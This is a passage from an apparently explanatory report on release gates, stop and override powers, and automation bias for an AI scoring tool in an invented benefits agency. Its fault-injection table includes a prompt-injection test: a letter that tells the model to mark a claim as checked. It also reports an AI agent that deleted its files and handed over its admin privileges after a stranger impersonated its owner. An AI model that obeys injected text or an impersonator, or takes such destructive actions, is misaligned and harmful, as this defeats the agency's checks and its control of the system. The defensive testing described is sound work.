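An output can reach an official without passing through the gate, or stay in use after the gate has closed. This happens most often through copied text. For example, a caseworker may paste a summary into a case note, where it remains after the agency suspends the tool. The gate cannot prevent this, but each output can include a reference number and version that are copied with the text, so that staff can search for it later.

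Reports and exports should read only from the released table and include the "withheld" marking. If a nightly spreadsheet for the debt team reads from the holding table instead, the team will receive every score that the gate withheld that day.

If a program caches scores so that pages load faster, the screen may show last week's score as current when the gate withholds today's. A caseworker may also have left a page open since before the suspension. The agency can apply expiring permission here too, by having the screen check with the gate every minute and hide the score unless the gate confirms that it is still valid.

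Unofficial chatbots are the hardest to deal with because staff turn to them when the gate withholds outputs. Blocking chatbot sites on office computers helps, but staff can still reach them on personal phones. Caseworkers have less reason to use them if a backup provides some of what they have lost, such as the dated list of documents. The agency can also compare traffic to chatbot sites during a suspension with traffic on an ordinary day to see whether use rises.

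### Breaking it on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see what the system does. It is the most direct way to find out whether a gate fails closed, because the code that handles failures rarely runs in normal use. The tests below use dummy claims on a copy of the invented agency's system. Another agency would set its own limits.

| Fault | The gate passes if |
|---|---|
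| Stop the policy engine while scores are coming in | It releases no further scores, and caseworkers see a notice within ten seconds |
| Load an empty rule file | It withholds every score |
| Delay one check beyond its deadline, then return a pass | It withholds the score, and the late pass changes nothing |
| Stop the monitor | It releases nothing more than 60 seconds after the last renewal |
| Fill the log disk | Every released score has a lineage record |
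| Fill the review queue | It releases nothing because of age, and new claims in the affected group go to caseworkers without scores |
| Restart the gate with scores withheld | The same scores are still withheld, with none lost or released |
| Remove an employer's pay return | The database and screen both show "withheld", and neither shows zero |
| Add a letter telling the model to mark the claim as checked | The gate still runs every check and ignores the instruction |
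| Request a withheld score through exports, old pages and the supplier's console | Every route refuses or shows "withheld" |

Testers should count the scores that reach the caseworker's side rather than rely on error messages, because a gate can correctly report a failure and still release the score. They should also repeat each test many times, triggering crashes at random moments, because timing faults may appear only when a crash coincides with a release.

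The agency should run the full list before the tool goes live and after every update to the model, the gate or the data feeds. At least once, it should also suspend the tool during a working day, after warning managers but not the caseworkers who use the scores. This shows whether caseworkers notice the banner and know how to carry on, whereas a technical test can only confirm that the banner appears.

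## Giving officials the power to override

Testing can show that a gate withholds outputs when it should, but the agency also has to decide who may control the gate. In the invented benefits agency, officials must be able to set aside a score, stop the tool and, occasionally, release a score the gate has withheld.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez treats stopping an AI system as an institutional practice, although the term "kill switch" suggests hardware. For any stop, Perez asks what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts.

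The invented agency can interrupt the scores, the written summaries and the nightly export to the debt team separately, but it cannot recall a letter already in the post. The easiest question to overlook is whose knowledge counts. A caseworker who knows a local employer may spot doubled pay figures hours before an engineer does, and a claimant who phones to say her wages have not changed may spot them even sooner. If only engineers can declare a fault, the tool keeps scoring while both reports wait for their attention.

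People who have the power to stop a system may not use it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and became caught in the steps. Anyone there could have pressed the marked stop button. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. An agency should therefore give many people the power to stop a system and give one named person on each shift the duty to do so.

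### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded about 1,400 incidents, and Perez resolved their disagreements under a set procedure. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

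In 972 of these, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies, government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers made the rest.

Perez then asked whether anyone could have stopped the system in the other 972 cases. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, no stop existed, though one was possible in principle. Nobody had the legal or institutional authority to stop the system in 506 of those cases, and nobody had the technical capacity in the other 126.

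Among tools that assist a human decision, the split is much more even than in these totals, with authority missing in 34 incidents and technical capacity in 25. But when Perez grouped the incidents by type of harm, authority was the missing element in 92 per cent of the economic ones, and a false debt is an economic harm. An agency should therefore check that it has both the authority and the technical means to stop its system. Both breakdowns were exploratory, and the coding of how autonomous each system was is among the least reliable in the study.

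The study has other limitations. The database contains only reported incidents, so it probably misses many cases where someone quietly stopped a system before it did harm. Perez also does not count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop, which raises the share of incidents with no stop. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed the classification of five.

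The split between authority and technical capacity is even weaker. Perez has no figure for how often the models agreed on it, and he coded harms from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as cases where legal authority was lacking, although he accepts that reliably screening such content is not technically feasible. Some individual codes are also debatable. For example, an Australian court set aside a "robodebt", a welfare debt that an automated system had raised. Perez counts this as a court-ordered stop, but the government had already stopped raising debts that way.

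The finding that most reported harms ran on without a stop is therefore much firmer than the explanation for it.

### Permissions, states and records

In software, each power needs a permission, a state and a record. The permission links an action to a role. The server has to check it on every request, because hiding a button does not stop someone from sending the command another way. The state is a field that other parts of the system read, with values such as "released", "withheld" or "set aside" for a score. The record is a log entry that nobody can edit.

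In a case override at the invented agency, the software marks the score as "set aside" but keeps the number, because deleting it would destroy evidence that the tool may have been wrong. The caseworker should also be able to set aside the summary or a single figure in it.

The UK Home Office's Electronic Monitoring Review Tool may have lacked this kind of override. It recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or switch to a device not fitted to the body. In a complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, Privacy International (2025), a campaign group, argues that caseworkers had no authority to find the tool's "harm score" too high, although the score set the minimum time on an ankle tag. It adds that the tool could not recommend ending monitoring and that its forms had no standard text for doing so. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool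 in August 2023, but Privacy International cites a May 2024 letter that mentions an automated recommendation. If the complaint is right, caseworkers could disagree with the tool only by choosing another option it offered. An override screen should offer every decision the law allows, including those the tool never recommends.

A system stop sets the gate to "suspended". The monitor also stops renewing the gate's permission to release scores, so releases end within a minute even if the gate doesn't receive the command to suspend.

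For a release override, the software should create a permit that covers one score and expires at a set time. The failed check should stay on, with its result unchanged, and the caseworker's screen should show the score with a label such as "Released after a failed check on pay data".

The software saves the record of a release before acting on it, as it does for any score. But it should carry out a stop before writing the record, so that a full log disk cannot keep a faulty tool running.

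The table gives a full set of permissions for the invented benefit tool.

| Action | Who may act | Evidence needed | Second approval | How long it lasts | What the software logs | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case override | The caseworker handling the claim | Their own reading of the file | None | For that score only. A new score needs a new decision. | Score, version, reason and the caseworker's decision | Team leader, using a random sample that includes accepted scores |
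| System stop, one function or group of claims | Any caseworker | One wrong score whose cause may affect other claims | None | Until the return to service | Name, time, reason and the claims affected | Duty manager, within an hour |
| System stop, whole tool | Any team leader, duty manager or on-call engineer, or the head of service | Reason to suspect a fault that is widespread or of unknown extent | None | Until the return to service | Name, time, reason and the last score released | Head of service or deputy, within two hours |
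| Release override | Duty manager | A document that does not depend on the doubtful data, such as a payslip | A trained reviewer who is not handling the claim and does not report to the duty manager | One score, until the end of the next working day | Failed check, document, both names and end time | Head of service, who reads every entry weekly |
| Return to service | Head of service | Passed tests on the repaired or restored version | A technical lead who did not make the repair | Until the next stop | Version, test results and both names | Internal audit, after every return |

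In the original example, the duty manager released a score of 87 because he assumed the claimant had a new job. Under these rules he would need her payslip, which would show that her pay had not doubled. The colleague who noticed the same error that afternoon could stop scoring for that employer's claims without waiting for the head of service.

The log should also record which version of the permission table applied, since a reviewer may need to know whether a manager held a power on a particular day. Kang, Yang and Amin (2025) propose something similar in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*: a central layer that runs on machine-readable policies and records which ones are in force. Their criterion for human control is looser. It requires authorised people to supervise, validate or be able to override critical decisions, so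 a system could meet it with a supervisor who cannot intervene.

### Why stopping should need less authority

In the table, one person can stop the tool on a suspicion, but releasing a score or restarting the tool takes two people and firmer evidence. The difference comes from the cost of being wrong. Chow's rule for withholding a single output extends to a stop. Let *q* be the probability that a suspected fault is real and *e* the share of scores it would make wrong. With *C* and *R* again the costs of a wrong score and of a review without one, stopping is worthwhile when

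*q* × *e* × *C* > *R*.

With the invented agency's costs of $400 and $30, and a fault that would make 30 per cent of scores wrong, stopping is worthwhile if *q* is above 25 per cent. The agency would break even if a team leader were mistaken three times out of four. This assumes that caseworkers make no errors without the tool.

The table has a separate row for small stops because a fault may affect only a few claims. If the doubled pay figures affected only ten of 2,000 claims, or 0.5 per cent, the same formula gives an average cost of $2 a claim for letting the tool run, even if the fault were certain. Handling every claim without a score would cost $30 each. Stopping only that employer's claims would save $400 on each of them at a cost of $30. But staff may not know how far a fault extends when they first notice it, so the agency may have to stop everything and restore the unaffected claims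 once staff have traced the bad data.

Stopping the tool by mistake also delays claims. If someone stopped the whole tool for two hours, 500 claims would arrive without scores. Caseworkers could decide 375 of them in that time, and clearing the other 125 would take about half a day once the tool was back. A mistaken stop lasting a whole day would leave 500 claims undecided, which would take two days to clear. The agency can limit these delays through the review deadlines in the table, without making the tool harder to stop. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the tool must still pass its tests before it returns to service, but these could be short if the version is unchanged.

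If nobody reviews a stop by the deadline, the software should alert someone more senior and leave the tool suspended. Managers should avoid reprimanding staff for honest mistakes, or staff will hesitate to stop the tool when a fault is real. If the same person stops it repeatedly, a manager should talk with them.

Some wrongful stops are deliberate. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. A stop command therefore needs a verified login, and it should only stop the tool. If the login system is down, an operations desk could take the request by phone and ring the person back on a number it already holds.

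The asymmetry reverses for some systems. With flood warnings, where the danger is a missed alert, one forecaster should be able to send an alert, but switching alerts off should take two. Perez gives the example of a process plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release of material it was meant to prevent. The general rule is that moving a system towards its safe state, which for the benefit tool is a stop, should need less authority than moving it away from that state.

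A second approval adds no protection if the reviewer reads the same notice as the duty manager and makes the same guess about a new job. The payslip does more to prevent a bad release than the second approval does.

### Three override controls from NIST

US agencies can base these permissions on three controls from NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53.

SI-10(1) covers manual override of input validation, the checks that reject implausible or badly formed data. SPARTA's *SI-10(1)*, an entry in a catalogue of spacecraft security measures, reproduces the control's wording, which requires the organisation to provide an override for the inputs it names, restrict its use to authorised individuals, and audit that use. In the invented agency, the control would apply when a manager accepts an income figure that the gate rejected because it had doubled in a month.

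AC-3(10) covers an audited override of automated access controls. The organisation specifies the conditions for using the override and the roles that may use it. The control suits a release override because the gate works through access rights. An agency should write narrow conditions that can be checked, such as "a payslip confirms the recorded income", because a broad condition like "operational need" would justify almost any override.

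AC-3(2), dual authorisation, requires approval from two authorised people before the system carries out a command or action on the organisation's list. NIST suggests rotating these duties to reduce the risk of collusion. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety needs an immediate response. The invented agency would therefore list release overrides and the return to service, but not system stops.

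None of the three controls sets an end time for an override. They also let the agency decide who reads the audit log, so the table includes a named reviewer and a deadline.

### Using disputes as a trigger

Case overrides can show that the whole tool has a problem. Suppose that caseworkers in the invented agency normally dispute 10 scores a day. If the disputes are independent of each other, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly *k* disputes on a day with an average of λ is

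e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

With an average of 10 disputes a day, the chance of 20 or more is about 0.35 per cent. A gate that suspends the tool at 20 disputes will therefore do so by chance about once in 290 working days. If a fault raises the average to 30, the count has a 98 per cent chance of reaching the limit the same day. Even then, the twentieth dispute would come on average more than five hours into an eight-hour day, after the tool had produced about 1,300 scores.

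The independence assumption overstates the trigger's reliability. One caseworker may dispute several claims from the same employer, or two colleagues may discuss their cases. If disputes always came in pairs, still averaging 10 a day, false alarms would occur about once every 31 working days, and the chance of catching the larger fault on the same day would fall to 93 per cent. The agency should check any limit against several months of its own counts before relying on it.

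Smaller faults have to be detected by counting over a longer period, as with the random audits. If a fault raises disputes from 10 a day to only 15, the daily limit has about a 12 per cent chance of catching it on any one day. A weekly limit of 70 disputes would have about a 73 per cent chance of catching it within the week, and would cause a false alarm about once in four years.

A fault affecting only ten claims may never reach either limit, so the agency should also count disputes by cause. For example, it could suspend scoring for an employer after three disputes in one day about that employer's pay return. This depends on caseworkers recording the cause of each dispute, and a short list of reasons to choose from will usually be enough for that.

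The records can also help engineers decide whether to roll the system back. If disputes rise from 10 to 30 a day just after an update, the update is the most likely cause, and restoring the previous version is sensible. If disputes rise without an update, the cause is more likely to be a data feed or a change in benefit rules, and rollback may not help. A low number of disputes is weak evidence that the tool is working, because automation bias can lead officials to accept wrong scores.

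### Asking for reasons only when staff disagree

Any extra work needed to dispute an output can reduce the number of disputes. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends which immigration cases staff should act on. *IPIC* (2023), a Home Office user guide for its reporting and offender management teams, describes how to respond to a recommendation. To accept one, the user selects "Accept" and then "Confirm". To reject one, the user also has to tick at least one reason, or select "reason not listed" and explain. Placing a case on hold also requires a reason.

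Privacy International says that caseworkers must enter an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. The guide broadly supports this, but caseworkers can simply tick a listed reason if one fits, and the screen marks the box for further detail as optional. The group's complaint also says that staff who reject a recommendation must make sure the case does not return to the tool for the same recommendation. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the complaint calls such features "design nudges" towards acceptance.

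In its guide, the Home Office tells staff to check the person's record in other systems before making any decision. Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, which staff must enter separately. The Home Office also told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. None of this shows how much one extra tick changes what staff do. In November 2024 the ICO accepted, in a freedom of information case, that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool, but in August 2025 it was investigating Privacy International's complaint under data protection law.

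Even a small deterrent could weaken a dispute trigger. Suppose the invented agency sets its limit at 20 disputes a day, then adds a page of questions that makes caseworkers skip half their overrides. A fault would then cause 15 disputes a day instead of 30, and the chance of catching it on a given day would fall from 98 to 12 per cent.

Asking officials for a reason every time they accept a score would be fairer, but with 2,000 claims a day they would probably click through many of the requests carelessly. The agency could instead ask for a reason on one in 20 accepted scores, chosen at random, and make disputing a score as quick as accepting it.

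Later checks on a decision can also favour one outcome. According to Privacy International's reading of the training material for the ankle-tag tool, quality checkers could send back a decision to move someone off a tag, but only gave feedback when the caseworker kept the tag on. Caseworkers under that system would learn that keeping the tag on was less likely to cause them trouble.

### Overrides that never expire and owners who are off duty

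A temporary exception can become permanent. Suppose an employer in the invented example changes its payroll software, and a manager exempts its claims from the income check for a week to avoid false alarms. Nobody removes the exemption. Four months later, an update doubles that employer's pay figures, and the gate releases every affected score. The software should require an end date for every exemption and restore the check on that date unless two people approve an extension. Unlike an override that releases one score, an exemption for a whole employer also needs testing first, because it changes the gate's rules.

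A case override can last too long as well. If setting aside one score also hides all of that claimant's future scores, a caseworker's judgement about the claimant's pay in March will still suppress warnings the following year.

The person allowed to press the stop button may be away. If the invented agency had only one such person, who was unreachable for 15 per cent of working hours, the tool would produce about 300 scores a day with nobody able to stop it. With three people whose absences were unrelated, the figure would be about seven. In practice absences overlap, because colleagues take the same holidays, attend the same meetings and lose the same network connection.

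The agency needs a rota with a named person and a deputy for every hour the tool runs, including the evenings when engineers install updates and the nights when the debt team's export goes out. If neither answers within ten minutes, the operations desk should have the authority to stop the tool. The agency can test the rota by ringing the person on duty without warning and timing how long they take to stop a test copy of the tool.

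## Whether officials use the override

The best evidence from real offices on whether officials override wrong outputs, and whether they do it well, is mixed and predates language models.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send each case for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, using records such as a family's past contact with welfare services and the courts. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home scored 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigation.

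Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with what workers did. Their sample was 11,802 cases in which the worker had a real choice.

Workers sent 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory for investigation, but only 57 per cent of those that the fault had mislabelled. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases scored from 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The results supported their judgement, as the county went on to open a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in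 that range.

This is good evidence that officials can correct a faulty tool, though the effect on mislabelled cases was modest. Workers still investigated more than half of them. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because many of the errors were small and even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction.

Conditions in Allegheny also favoured the workers. They heard what the caller said and could open the original records, which the fault had not affected. They had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The study analysed past events rather than a planned experiment, so it cannot show which of these conditions mattered most.

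The workers seem to have corrected individual cases without recognising the fault behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. Officials can therefore correctly override individual cases for a long time without anyone realising that the system needs to be stopped.

### Polish clerks and American judges

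From 2014 to 2019, all of Poland's job centres had to use software that sorted unemployed people into profiles, as *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software gave each entry between 0 and 8 points. The total decided the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for, according to GISWatch.

Clerks reportedly changed the result only rarely, but apparently not because they trusted it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent concluded that the system should change.

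The number of changed profiles may also understate the clerks' influence. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that using the software required a great deal of discretion. Clerks can alter a profile without overriding it by rewording a question or deciding how to record a vague answer. The system ended after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the system used. The ruling did not settle whether the clerks' oversight was effective.

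American judges override their tools much more often. Many courts use risk assessments that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be rearrested if released before trial. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews studies from several US jurisdictions in which judges frequently overrode a recommendation to release and detained the defendant instead. Judges were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

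A judge can be right to depart from a risk score because bail decisions involve more than risk, but this does not easily explain a racial gap between people with equal scores. Research in Kentucky, which De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, found two causes of such a gap. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

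Researchers studied Maryland sentencing recommendations that contained clerical mistakes. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow those that were too low. An agency that tested errors in only one direction could easily misjudge how readily its staff override wrong recommendations.

Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky found that judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An agency that measures overrides only in the first few months may therefore learn little about later years.

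### Newer experiments

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for SNAP, the US food benefit. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules. A control group worked alone, and everyone else saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and deliberately made some of them wrong, so they knew how accurate each "chatbot" was.

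| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers | Questions the caseworkers got right |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the poor chatbots helped caseworkers on average, but a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds on the easiest questions, those the control group answered best. Caseworkers also rejected good advice. When the chatbot was always right, they still answered only 65 per cent of the hardest questions correctly.

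Taking a multiple-choice test is very different from handling a benefits case, and these caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide claims. More than a third of them failed an attention check, although excluding them hardly changed the results. Current models can still give wrong suggestions. Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 77 per cent, on a separate set of SNAP questions run by Vals AI, a company that tests language models.

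In an experiment for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people notice unfair advice. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI programmed to be fair, and others from a generic one that discriminated. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

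However, EU Policy Lab (2024), a Commission research unit, reported in an early account of the experiment that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". They used their own judgement, but it did not help them tell fair advice from unfair. Replacing the AI did more good. EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that the fair version reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The older studies are consistent with this, so results from one office don't reliably predict results in another.

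### Green's case against human oversight

Green collected 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all of them depend on oversight that people cannot reliably provide.

An agency can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Giving that person discretion does not solve the problem, because people are poor at judging which outputs to override. Policies that call for meaningful oversight either do not define it or rely on measures backed by weak evidence. In the studies Green reviews, explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. Training reduced automation bias but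 did not eliminate it.

Part of the difficulty is that an agency usually adopts a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions, even though checking a prediction can be harder than making one.

Green also objects that the promise of oversight leads people to accept flawed tools. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that if a score may only support decisions that judges would make anyway, there is no reason to use it.

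Oversight policies can also move blame down to the person with the least control over the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers for a poor investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls such a person a "liability sponge". Htin writes that people blame social workers for ignoring the data if they override a tool and a child is hurt, and for the discrimination if they follow a tool that discriminates.

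The British Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system, which was not AI, and wrongfully prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches over losses that had never occurred. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats this as automation bias by an organisation, because managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of these people were stealing than that the software was faulty.

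Green is right that policymakers have assumed oversight works without checking. But his claim that people cannot do it is too broad when applied to the failures a release gate is meant to stop. Much of his evidence concerns people second-guessing a working model's predictions with little to go on but their own opinion. In Allegheny, the tool had bad data and workers could look at better data, and Green himself notes that the result there contrasts with other findings. A caseworker may be no better than the invented tool at guessing who has been overpaid, but still be able to see that a payslip shows half the income displayed on the screen.

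### What would work better

Green wants to replace reliance on individual officials with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why a tool suits the decision, and show by experiment that staff can oversee it and make better decisions with it. The public would then have to review and approve the report before the agency could use the tool. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, argues more narrowly that human overseers should be used only where they are proven to prevent harm in that particular case.

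Others would change the interface so that officials record a provisional decision before they see the tool's answer, which makes it harder for the answer to anchor them. Htin suggests this for sentencing, with a prompt to reconcile the provisional decision and the tool's answer if they differ. Green counts the approach among the more promising ideas and cites experiments in which it improved decisions.

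Management also affects whether officials use the override. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. The Army's training and procedures encouraged crews to trust the machine, while the Navy's favoured human judgement. Both systems had accidents, and in the AEGIS case the harm came from a bias against the automation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding must not damage anyone's career, for example by lowering their score on a case-closure target. A caseworker who has to decide 20 claims by the end of the day has a reason to accept whatever the tool recommends.

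Of these proposals, testing before deployment has the strongest support, because the same kind of safeguard worked in Allegheny and failed in the Commission's experiment. Asking people to decide first takes extra time on every case, and the evidence for it is encouraging but comes mostly from experiments. Explanations have done worst. Public approval may be a good idea on democratic grounds, but none of these studies measured whether it reduces wrong decisions.

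### Why an override rate proves little

Agencies often cite the share of outputs that officials override, because it is easy to count. Some official guidance even warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the tool too often, as Green notes. But an override rate mixes good overrides with bad ones. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong outputs that officials override, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they override. Then

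override rate = *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

In the invented agency, the gate releases about 1,948 scores on an ordinary day, eight of them wrong, and caseworkers override ten, or 0.5 per cent. If they correct seven wrong scores and change three correct ones, four errors remain, half as many as if nobody had intervened. At the same override rate, if they correct only one wrong score and change nine correct ones, there are 16 errors, twice as many as if they had accepted every score.

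If each mistake does equal harm, overrides reduce errors only when more than half of them are right. A target for overrides would probably make decisions worse, because staff who found too few errors would have to change correct scores to meet it. A very low override rate could mean that the tool is excellent, that staff have stopped checking its scores, or that disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing, as with the IPIC tool. A sudden change in the rate can still serve as a trigger.

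An agency can tell good overrides from bad only if it knows the right answers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that these are often missing or disputed, for example when people disagree about what counts as fair in hiring. For plain factual errors, an agency can get around this by planting errors itself, so that it knows the right answers in advance.

### A test with planted errors

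In a planted-error test, an agency gives staff some outputs it has deliberately made wrong and counts how many they correct.

1. Choose 60 closed claims on which two experienced reviewers, reading only the file, agree about the right outcome. Change the names and dates.
2. Alter the tool's output and leave the evidence in the file intact, so that a careful reader could find the mistake. Include false flags and false all-clears.
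3. Add two of these claims a day to the ordinary queue for 30 working days. Block any letter, debt or payment that would result from them.
4. Give the same 60 claims, without a score, to other caseworkers.
5. Count the errors that staff correct. Separately, count how often someone reports a possible fault in the tool.

Errors planted to test caseworkers should be rare, because caseworkers who find one in every second claim will become suspicious and perform better than usual. Managers should tell them that these tests take place, but not when, and should not use the results to discipline anyone.

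Suppose that staff correct 45 of the 60, or 75 per cent. With so few claims, the true rate could be rather different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Here it runs from about 63 to 84 per cent. Four times as many planted errors would narrow it to between 69 and 80 per cent. The formula treats every claim as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if a few caseworkers handle most of the test.

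On an ordinary day, a 75 per cent correction rate would leave two of the eight wrong scores in use, with an interval of about one to three. Staff may correct a smaller share in practice, because an error that gets past the gate is probably harder to spot than one invented for a test. If the agency wants to credit its staff's corrections when it sets the gate's threshold, it should use the 63 per cent figure.

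An average can also obscure a serious weakness in catching one type of fault. The 45 corrections might consist of 19 of 20 doubled pay figures, 18 of 20 outdated addresses, and 8 of 20 summaries that omitted a letter explaining the extra income. Staff would then be catching nearly all of the first two faults but only 40 per cent of the omissions. That last figure is rough, with an interval from 22 to 61 per cent, but low enough to justify a check in the gate or a list of the file's documents beside each summary.

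The results for caseworkers who had no score show how much of the problem is automation bias. If they decided 54 of the 60 claims correctly (90 per cent), seeing a wrong score lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, with a range of roughly 2 to 28. If they decided only 45 correctly, the same number as caseworkers who saw a wrong score, the claims were simply difficult, and warning staff about automation bias would achieve nothing.

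Agencies should run a test like this before launch, when a bad result can still stop the project, and at least once a year after that. Repeating it is important because officials' behavior can drift, as the Kentucky judges' did. Agencies can then use old test cases in training to show new staff what the tool's mistakes look like.

### Losing the skill that the fallback needs

When the agency suspends its tool, caseworkers have to find overpayments unaided, and they may have become worse at it. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who had begun to use AI that points out possible growths during bowel examinations. According to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the study covered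 four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022, and the centres introduced the AI in late 2021.

The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives the difference as 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspected over-reliance on the AI was part of the cause.

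The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the centres at the same time. The analysis took account of patients' age and sex, but Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had made the doctors worse. Other research suggests the opposite. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called the findings of a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal.

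Office work also differs from colonoscopy, because a doctor has to notice a growth on a moving image, while a caseworker can read a file twice and ask a colleague. But both have to notice things that nobody has pointed out, and they lose practice at this when a tool does it for them. An agency should take the Polish result as a reason to measure its own staff's performance, without assuming a fall of the same size.

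Even a moderate loss of speed from lack of practice could halve the time available for repairs. At 1,500 claims a day without scores, the invented agency reaches its limit on waiting times after 15 working days. If lack of practice cut that rate by a fifth, to 1,200, the agency would reach the limit after seven and a half.

New staff are a bigger worry than existing staff losing skill, because turnover could gradually leave an office with nobody who has done the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers hired after the tool was introduced would have caught its errors as well as colleagues who had learned the job without it.

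### Practising without the system

Caseworkers can get regular practice from the random audit, in which staff already decide 100 claims a day without seeing the score. If the invented agency has 100 caseworkers and shares the audit among them, each decides one of these claims a day at no extra cost. Giving the whole audit to specialist auditors would keep only the auditors in practice.

Longer exercises show whether people know where the paper guidance is and how quickly the queue grows, which tests on single claims cannot. They also create a backlog. If one team in ten worked without scores for a week, about 250 claims would be left undecided, which the agency could clear in little more than a day. Managers should keep urgent hardship claims out of the exercises and end an exercise early if claimants start to wait too long.

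The limits below are illustrative. If a drill shows that staff work more slowly than the plan assumes, the agency should shorten the time limit for its safe state straight away, because retraining takes longer.

| When | Exercise | What to measure | If the result is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month in the job | New caseworkers decide every claim without a score | Share of decisions that a reviewer agrees with | Delay access to the tool until the share reaches 90 per cent |
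| Every working day | Each caseworker decides one audit claim from the file, then sees the score | Accuracy without the score, by team and by length of service | Give refresher training that uses old planted errors |
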